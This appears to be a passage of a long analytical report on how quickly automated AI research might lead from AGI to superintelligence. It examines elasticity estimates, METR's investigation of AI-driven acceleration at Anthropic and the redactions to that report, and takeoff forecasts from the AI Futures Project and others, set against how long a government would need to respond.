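Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, one can probably replace the other. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible. They then accounted for the growth of leading models, which meant that an experiment close to full size needed more computing every year. The cost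 of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional thinking is useless without additional experiments.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it more or less implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

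The disagreement is over how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch errors before an experiment began, choose more promising ideas and stop a test as soon as its result was clear. More efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve full-size training and research experiments in the same proportion. A company could repeat last year's experiments with less computing power and still be unable to run more tests at the size of its newest model. Small experiments are probably good enough for many refinements of existing methods. They would be less useful for finding methods that only work at a large scale, and Eth and Davidson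 concede that some past gains came from such methods.

Training time could also slow progress. If a new model takes two months to train and can't be improved any other way, a company can train at most six generations a year, however clever its AI researchers are. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could train its next model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. It could also improve models without retraining them, by giving them better tools and instructions.

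### How long acceleration could last

When something's growth rate rises as it grows, the result is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption" and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of a runaway explosion. They write that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before then, so the curve flattens into an S-shape. Nobody knows when automated AI research would slow in this way.

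A runaway explosion needs λ to stay above β through every doubling. An estimate from past data is weak evidence about the later doublings, because β could rise as AI researchers use up the easier discoveries. Eth and Davidson agree that the returns must eventually fall to zero at some physical limit. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science and may be far from the cleverest possible.

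The objection is a strong one against unlimited growth, but the window could be short even if growth is limited. If λ − β starts at 0.2, as in the example, but falls to −0.2 after the fifth doubling, each later doubling takes longer than the last. The ten doublings still take only 33 months, compared with 40 if progress had never accelerated. Efficiency would have risen a thousandfold by the time the curve looked like an S, and a government that needed 40 months to act would be too late.

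### Tests that take physical time

Software can go through many rounds of trial and error in a day, but testing a drug or a new material is limited by the speed of physical processes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that searches for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent picks, and every agent waits equally long for the result.

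In this model, an agent that picks the best available hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, is at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. It approaches that limit only when nearly all the hypotheses are worthless, because a random choice then almost always fails. When each test took 100 units of time, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units to find every improvement. With digital tests that took one unit, it needed 9.4 units.

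Luuk built much of this result into the simulation. The agents cannot invent a faster test, run several tests at once or work out an answer without testing. A real superintelligence might do some of these things, so the simulation's ninefold limit is no guide to how much faster real research could become. The simulation is more useful for showing how waiting can take up most of an agent's time once it rarely makes a bad choice. When Luuk also made some of the digital steps wait for authorisation, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because the delay took up a much larger part of its time.

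MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than drug development or particle physics. Most AI research belongs in the faster group, so slow physical experiments are a weak reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence, which requires only cognitive ability. They would still slow the chip-design loop, because somebody has to make and test each new chip.

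### Routes that don't depend on the loop

The window could also close without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time:

- Companies scale up AGI with more computing power.
- Researchers discover a new kind of AI that works better than today's.
- Large numbers of AGI systems work together and outperform any human organisation.
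- AI systems improve their successors.

Scaling alone could change a great deal within a few years. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold and the efficiency of training methods threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by at least three quarters every year. A project that cost $1 billion to run on the first AGI would then cost about $250,000 six years later.

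AI systems are cheap to copy, which makes the third route easier. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, a very large group of human-level systems might qualify even if no single member was much cleverer than a person. That depends on how well the systems coordinate, and copies that all make the same mistakes would be little better than a single system.

Several things could slow these routes down. Capabilities may improve by only a fixed amount each time computing power multiplies, which would make progress slow even if spending kept rising. Good training data may run out, although AI systems may be able to generate their own by acting in simulations or the real world. More advanced systems might need much more computing power to run, which would offset many of the savings. Tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate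 them.

Genewein and colleagues write that nobody can rule out continued acceleration over the next few years, but that the current approach may equally reach its limits by the end of the decade. Because the uncertainty is so large, they doubt that a central forecast is much use to decision-makers. They also suggest that society may go through a series of large changes as AI advances, rather than one sudden change when AGI arrives.

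### Months or decades

The length of the transition depends on the initial pace of progress as well as on whether progress then accelerates. The next table shows how long ten doublings of software efficiency would take with a fixed stock of chips and λ equal to 1.

| Returns to research effort | First doubling takes 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 13 months | 3.3 years |
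| 1.25 | 6 months | 23 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 40 months | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 20 months | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 18 years | 53 years |
| 0.5 | 85 years | 341 years | 1,023 years |

Eth and Davidson's range for returns, 0.5 to 2, covers the whole table, from three months to a thousand years. The first column also shows that the window can be short even if progress doesn't accelerate. If the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.83, each later doubling takes slightly longer than the one before, but ten doublings still take only 20 months.

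The longest times are misleading, because companies are unlikely to stop buying chips. If their computing power doubles every year and the returns are below 1, the equation implies that software growth settles at

growth in computing power × r / (1 − r),

where r stands for the returns. At returns of 0.5, that is one doubling a year, so the 341 years in the bottom row become less than ten. At 0.83 it is five doublings a year, which is faster than the three a year at which the example began. Growth in computing power can therefore keep the window fairly short even when the software loop would fade on its own.

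Software progress would be slower if research effort could grow only as fast as the supply of chips for experiments. Software growth would then settle at r times the growth in computing power. If r is 1.25 and computing power doubles every year, ten doublings of software take about 8 years. Without that limit, they take 23 months, even on a fixed stock of chips. The elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine therefore makes a difference of six years in this example. The period between AGI and superintelligence would last decades only if experiments were a bottleneck and the chip supply grew slowly, or if superintelligence were many more than ten doublings away.

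No experiment can yet show how far away superintelligence is, or what returns research will yield once AI does all of it. The starting pace of progress is easier to study because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies.

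## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the increase probably came from the company's own use of AI. METR published these conclusions on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for them, and data from other sources suggest a smaller effect, or at least a less certain one.

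### The investigation

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the material they saw included benchmark results for internal models, records of training methods and computing power, headcount, the amount of code staff wrote and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project. METR reached its own judgements but relied on Anthropic for nearly all the facts.

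The newest data came from three unreleased systems, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year its models gained about as much on the index as in the previous two.

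That interval describes the uncertainty in one index. METR's overall judgement is that the speed-up is around twofold, though it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR offers it as a judgement. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, although most of those who worked on the project accept the doubling.

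METR had not expected a large acceleration. Discoveries get harder and progress has depended heavily on adding computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sceptics changed their minds after seeing the data, which counts in favour of the finding.

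### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR worked mainly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power in 2026, but it had also been adding more every year before that, so compute could explain the faster progress only if it had started growing at a faster rate.

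Other explanations are harder to exclude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

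If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its progress by about 1.7. With the same 80 per cent share, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. AI may therefore be speeding up research at Anthropic by rather less than a factor of two, even if the headline figure is correct.

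When investigators attribute an effect by elimination, any cause they overlook ends up in the remainder. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think Anthropic may owe much of its faster progress to inputs, such as spending, that grew more quickly than before, though they do not settle how large a part AI played. Their view does not directly contradict METR, whose confident statement covers only training compute. Anthropic could have increased its spending on staff, data or experiments faster than before. METR says it considered such causes, but most of its reasoning about the 80 per cent figure is secret.

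### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. A researcher may finish a piece of code in a twelfth of the time and then wait as long as before for a training run, a free chip or a colleague's decision. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of their work and did not speed up the rest, they would finish everything about twice as fast.

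Surveying people also has problems. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Experiments that make developers do some tasks without AI may understate its benefit, whereas self-reports can exaggerate it. METR (2026) studied 57 open-source developers, whom it paid $50 an hour, and found that the developers and tasks missing from the experiment might be the ones that benefited most from AI. Developers who rely on AI for a particular task have little reason to submit it to a study that might make them do it by hand.

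OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, which is a better question than asking them to estimate a multiplier. OpenAI reports that the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. A team willing to lose 40 of its 100 people to keep the agents must think that 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, which implies a gain of about 1.7 times. The question was hypothetical, but the implied gain is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the Slack polls.

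Code output gives another high number. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. METR argues in a note that a rise of this size makes it plausible that researchers have gained more than twofold, which is still far less than eightfold. Some of the extra code will be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside the AI companies, where programmers' activity rose several times as much as their software releases.

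### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also declined a few of METR's data requests during the investigation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether a finding relied on redacted evidence.

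METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert might have concluded from the same material that AI caused half the acceleration, or nearly all of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models.

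Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

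McCandlish has a reasonable case for hiding training methods, since methods that speed up progress would help careless companies as well as careful ones. The case is weaker for measurements that would do little to help a competitor catch up. OpenAI publishes how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, and Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold comparable evidence. Neither of McCandlish's reasons would prevent Anthropic from showing a government the full report in confidence.

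He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Later work by METR may be easier to check. Under a separate arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's internal risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions.

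### Released models and catching up

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this, he thinks, because the acceleration is hard to see in them. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because METR had data from newer, unreleased models.

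Public data for the whole industry show even less sign of acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, and that rate did not double in October 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic started from behind. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leading models, and METR itself warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

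The result depends heavily on the starting rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, while the industry's best models gained 14 throughout. Anthropic would be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry. A company that is behind can improve faster for a while by adopting methods others have already found.

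Catching up is a less convincing explanation for the latest models. Anthropic's unreleased systems are better than any the public has seen, so the company can no longer be following published work alone. But its rivals also have unreleased models, and OpenAI's was strong enough to produce a proposed solution to the fluid-flow problem in September. Only a comparison of internal models could show whether Anthropic has overtaken its rivals or only caught up with them.

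### What AI does by itself

So far, AI has sped up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon.

AI companies have begun to publish measures of AI's share of their research work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this share, along with how well people oversee the AI's actions and how each company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic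 used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how they judge research could affect the whole series.

AI's quarter of the research may produce less than a quarter of the progress, because AI will first take over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and those may contribute less than the tasks that remain. The figure could also understate AI's effect, since it leaves out Claude's help with work that people still lead.

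OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This description makes the system sound more capable than it appears in the company's own records. Technology site Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. In November OpenAI reported that its agents, working on their own, succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours. They successfully launched training runs 35 per cent of the time.

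Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models now have more capable successors. But the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI was very useful for carrying out research but much less useful for deciding what to research.

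### Longer tasks or more reliable ones

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam bases this on OpenAI's records, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far less between June and October than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would predict.

His conclusion depends partly on the choice of 80 per cent. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough check is to fit METR's time-horizon curve to the two figures for each month, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

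| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The task length at 50 per cent success doubles about every five months, not far from the pace on benchmarks, but the length at 80 per cent has hardly changed. The 80 per cent figures are unreliable because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks, although the October figure is close to Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes. Both rows may understate the improvement if researchers gave AI harder work over time.

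On these figures, agents have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at completing short tasks reliably. How much this speeds up research depends on how much work it takes to check the results. If a test can show within minutes whether new code runs faster, a company can launch ten attempts and keep the one that works. The agents save far less time if an experienced researcher has to spend an hour reading each result and half of the results are wrong.

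OpenAI's researchers are running more agent attempts, or longer ones. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, more than double the September figure. If spending grows much faster than results, some of the current speed-up comes from buying more AI labour rather than from better AI.

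### A faster pace or an accelerating one

METR's figure of 1.9 is the average since October 2025, and different paths could have led to it. The pace might have jumped once and stayed at the new level, or it might have been rising all year. The next table measures progress in years at Anthropic's old pace and assumes that each path reaches 1.9 years of progress by October 2026.

| What happens to the pace | Pace in October 2026 | Progress in the following year |
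|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 1.9, then returns to the old level after a year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jumps to 1.9 and stays there | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rises by about 10 per cent every month | 3.2 | 6.1 |

All three paths give the same one-year total. A government that expected the second and got the third would face six years of progress in 12 months instead of about two years' worth. To tell the paths apart, it would need to know how the pace changed within the year, but a handful of new models provides only a few data points.

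Some evidence suggests that the pace is still rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and warned that it might therefore be underestimating the acceleration. The published estimates have also gone up. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, compared with 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9. But 1.5 was a minimum, and all three figures lie within METR's interval. Part of the rise may come from adding new models to a noisy series.

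METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This included the computing power needed for experiments, a constraint Whitfill and Wu could not settle from public data. METR changed its view several times during the investigation as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

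A rising pace would still not prove that AI research had become a self-sustaining loop. People at Anthropic are handing more of their work to Claude, and each transfer can speed up research once. When they have nothing left to hand over, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research effort were above 1. AI companies are also increasing their spending on people and chips, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if that spending stopped growing. One year of doubled progress at one company cannot show whether the acceleration would continue. Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

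Even Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. In its August risk report, it did not believe that its models had doubled the pace of its research. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a share filing of 2 November, quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify significant accelerations until they had happened, and warned that it might soon meet its own definition of a dramatic acceleration. Eight days later, an updated version treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească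 singură*.

About 13 months passed between the start of the acceleration and METR's public estimate of its size. If recognition took the hypothetical government in the first section 13 months instead of six, its total delay would rise from 27 months to 34.

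## Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

If a government needs 13 months to recognise AGI and another 21 to respond, it will act in time only if the period between AGI and superintelligence lasts at least 34 months. Few people have forecast the length of this period, and most forecasts give a date for only one milestone. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", counting from November 2026. If that naive reading is right, the period could last anywhere from days to months, depending on when AGI arrives during that year.

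Subtracting a forecast date for AGI from one for superintelligence does not reliably give the time between them. The difference between the two median dates may not equal the median gap, because superintelligence may follow fastest in cases where AGI comes early. Metaculus's two dates for AGI are about four years apart, but that difference does not measure the time to superintelligence, because both milestones are versions of AGI.

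### Who has forecast the gap

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its forecasters mostly avoid the term AGI and use narrower milestones:

- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman coder:** a somewhat stronger version, as good as the best human coder in AI research but faster, and cheap enough to run in many copies.
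- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI that can do all AI research and makes human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, would have arrived by the fourth milestone and might arrive before the first. The last milestone is much easier to reach than superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, which must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The forecast time to their version would presumably be longer.

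The AI Futures Project published its *Takeoff Forecast* in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, and replaced the forecast's method in December with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecasts again on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. The table also includes Tom Davidson's forecasts and a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey that gave the dates 2047 and 2116.

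| Forecast | From | To | Median and range | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do every job | Significantly superhuman AI | Under 1 year | Davidson's own guess |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | AI researcher vastly better than the best human | 8 months (2 months to about 7 years) | Coder arrives in March 2027; no growth in computing power |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | As above |
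| AI Futures Model with Eli Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 5 years (26% under 1 year, 43% under 3) | AI does not speed up chip production |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years (30% under 1 year, 60% under 3) | Unclear whether a deliberate slowdown counts |
| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1.5 years | As above |
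| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | At least a 35–65% chance of under 14 months (inferred below) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Software improvements alone keep accelerating |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better than people at every task | Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Human-level AI arrives at some point |

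Davidson built his 2023 model to predict the approach to AGI. It also produced figures for the period after AGI, but the AI Futures Project notes that he never claimed it modelled that period well. His guess that superintelligence would follow AGI in under a year is therefore informed opinion. The model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own inputs. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

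### A century of research in one year

AI 2027 first estimates how long each step towards superintelligence would take if people did all the research. Its central figures are 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 years from there to a researcher vastly better than any human, and another 95 years to superintelligence. It then estimates how much AI would speed up research at each stage, with a superhuman coder making it 5 times as fast and a superhuman researcher 25 times.

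The first step would take almost ten months at 5 times the human pace and two months at 25 times. Because the speed rises during the step, the forecast is four months. The second step takes another four. A one-year takeoff then leaves four months for the remaining research, which would take 95 years at the human pace, so AI would have to work at nearly 300 times that pace on average over those months.

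Nobody has seen research proceed at anything like 300 times the human pace. The forecasters also don't claim to know how much work the last step involves. Their 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years of work at the human pace, which would take between three days and more than three thousand years at 300 times that pace. A government could reasonably consider a one-year window on the strength of the forecast, but the central figure alone deserves little weight.

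The *AI 2027* story is not separate evidence for the same result. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the takeoff forecast helped set the time between milestones, but otherwise mainly set out reasoning the group already had. The group changed little, because making the takeoff twice as fast or half as fast would have meant rewriting much of the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* advises readers to treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, faster than most of the group expected.

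### How the AI Futures Model gets its answer

The newer model has three stages. The first runs from today to the automated coder, the second from there to the superhuman researcher, and the third from there to superintelligence. Only the last two are relevant to the period between AGI and superintelligence.

In the second stage, AI can write all the code, but people still decide what to investigate. The AI still lacks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how fast that taste improves. A shortage of chips for experiments reduces the benefit of faster coding. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and each improvement in its taste helps it find the next one.

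The forecasters run the model many times, drawing each input from a range. In some runs, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence is delayed until more computing power is available.

A useful way to compare runs is to ask whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes longer than the last. For simplicity, count only the gains from better taste and call the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one *b*. If *b* is below 1, progress keeps accelerating. Three inputs determine it:

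- how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one,
- how quickly AI's taste improves as models become more powerful,
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The parameter *b* is the ratio of each doubling's duration to that of the one before. It was about 0.7 in the AI 2027 model, so each doubling would take 30 per cent less time than the last. In the newer model, with Lifland's median inputs, *b* is 1.2, so each doubling would take 20 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes four months and superintelligence requires six doublings, the total is about 12 months with a *b* of 0.7 and about 40 months with a *b* of 1.2. The uncertainty is wide, with *b* below 1 in 38 per cent of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17 per cent.

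Many runs in which better taste could not sustain an acceleration still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the company keeps adding chips. The AI 2027 model left out this growth in computing power, so the two models' forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence differ less than the difference in *b* might suggest.

The forecast length of the period depends most on the second of the three inputs, the rate at which AI's research taste improves. The forecasters had no direct measurement of this rate for systems this capable. They looked at how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to exceptional human performance on other measures, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar rate. In August 2026 Lifland raised his central value from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, partly because of preliminary results from a new test of research taste. Kokotajlo was already using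 a value of 3.

Several other inputs could extend the period from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. One is how much an AI must improve on the superhuman researcher before it matches top experts in every other field. Others are how fast software was improving in 2024, how much a top researcher's taste contributes, and how much research progress falls when experiments get less computing power.

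Lifland's own median is two years, compared with five for the model with his inputs. His is shorter mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and manufacturing chips and in automating the wider economy. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These reasons are sensible, but he relies entirely on judgement in using them to raise the chance of a window under three years from 43 to 60 per cent. He accepts that unknown mistakes in the model are probably a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but thinks the reasons to expect a faster one are stronger.

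A later correction, in August 2026, instead made very fast takeoffs less likely. Until then the model had ignored the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, then allowed for unforeseen delays by giving a quarter of his simulations a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. In most of the others, he capped that period at two, five or ten years to allow for faster chip production. These round numbers are clearly guesses, and they show how much the model leaves to the forecaster's opinion.

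### Two forecasts from the same starting point

*AI 2027* and the newer AI Futures Model give different forecasts partly because they start counting from different milestones. *AI 2027* starts from the superhuman coder and has a median of about a year to superintelligence, which implies a chance of about 50 per cent within a year. The AI Futures Model starts from the automated coder and gives a 26 per cent chance within a year.

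But the superhuman coder is the more advanced of the two and should arrive later, so less progress remains before superintelligence. When the AI Futures Project also ran the new model starting from the superhuman coder, 38 per cent of the simulations reached superintelligence at least as fast as the AI 2027 median.

| | Chance of superintelligence within about a year |
|---|---|
| AI 2027 model, from the superhuman coder | 50% |
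| AI Futures Model, from the superhuman coder | 38% |
| AI Futures Model, from the automated coder | 26% |

About half the disagreement therefore disappears when both forecasts start from the same milestone. The remaining 12 points reflect real differences between the models, mainly the slower improvement in research taste. Largely the same people made both forecasts, and both use Lifland's inputs, so the comparison leaves out many of the differences that would separate him from a sceptic.

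The same comparison with the 2022 survey does not narrow the gap between the forecasts. The median researcher in that survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI. Lifland's median implies a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of the automated coder. Human-level AI, as the survey defines it, is much more advanced than the automated coder, so starting his two years from that later point could only raise his figure.

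The survey's milestones also cover physical work, while the AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks. An AI could be superintelligent by Lifland's definition years before robots were better than people at plumbing and surgery. In that case, the surveyed researchers were estimating the length of a later period, which would begin after the one in Lifland's forecast had ended.

These differences affect whether preparation passes the earlier test, which multiplies the chance of a short window by the harm that a ready control would prevent. If a government's original 27-month delay starts when the automated coder arrives, the window would be too short about half the time on Lifland's figures and a little over a third of the time on the model's. Preparation is then worthwhile if the harm prevented is two or three times the cost, but if the survey's 10 per cent is right, the harm has to be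 ten times the cost.

### The forecasts after METR's report

METR's findings in November surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as implying that it was. They now all expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

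These dates imply something about how long one step would take. AI that matches top experts at virtually everything must be able to do AI research, so it cannot come much before the superhuman researcher. If it arrives before 2028, both milestones fall within the 14 months after the update. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35 to 65 per cent chance that less than 14 months separate the two. Going from matching top experts to superintelligence would take additional time.

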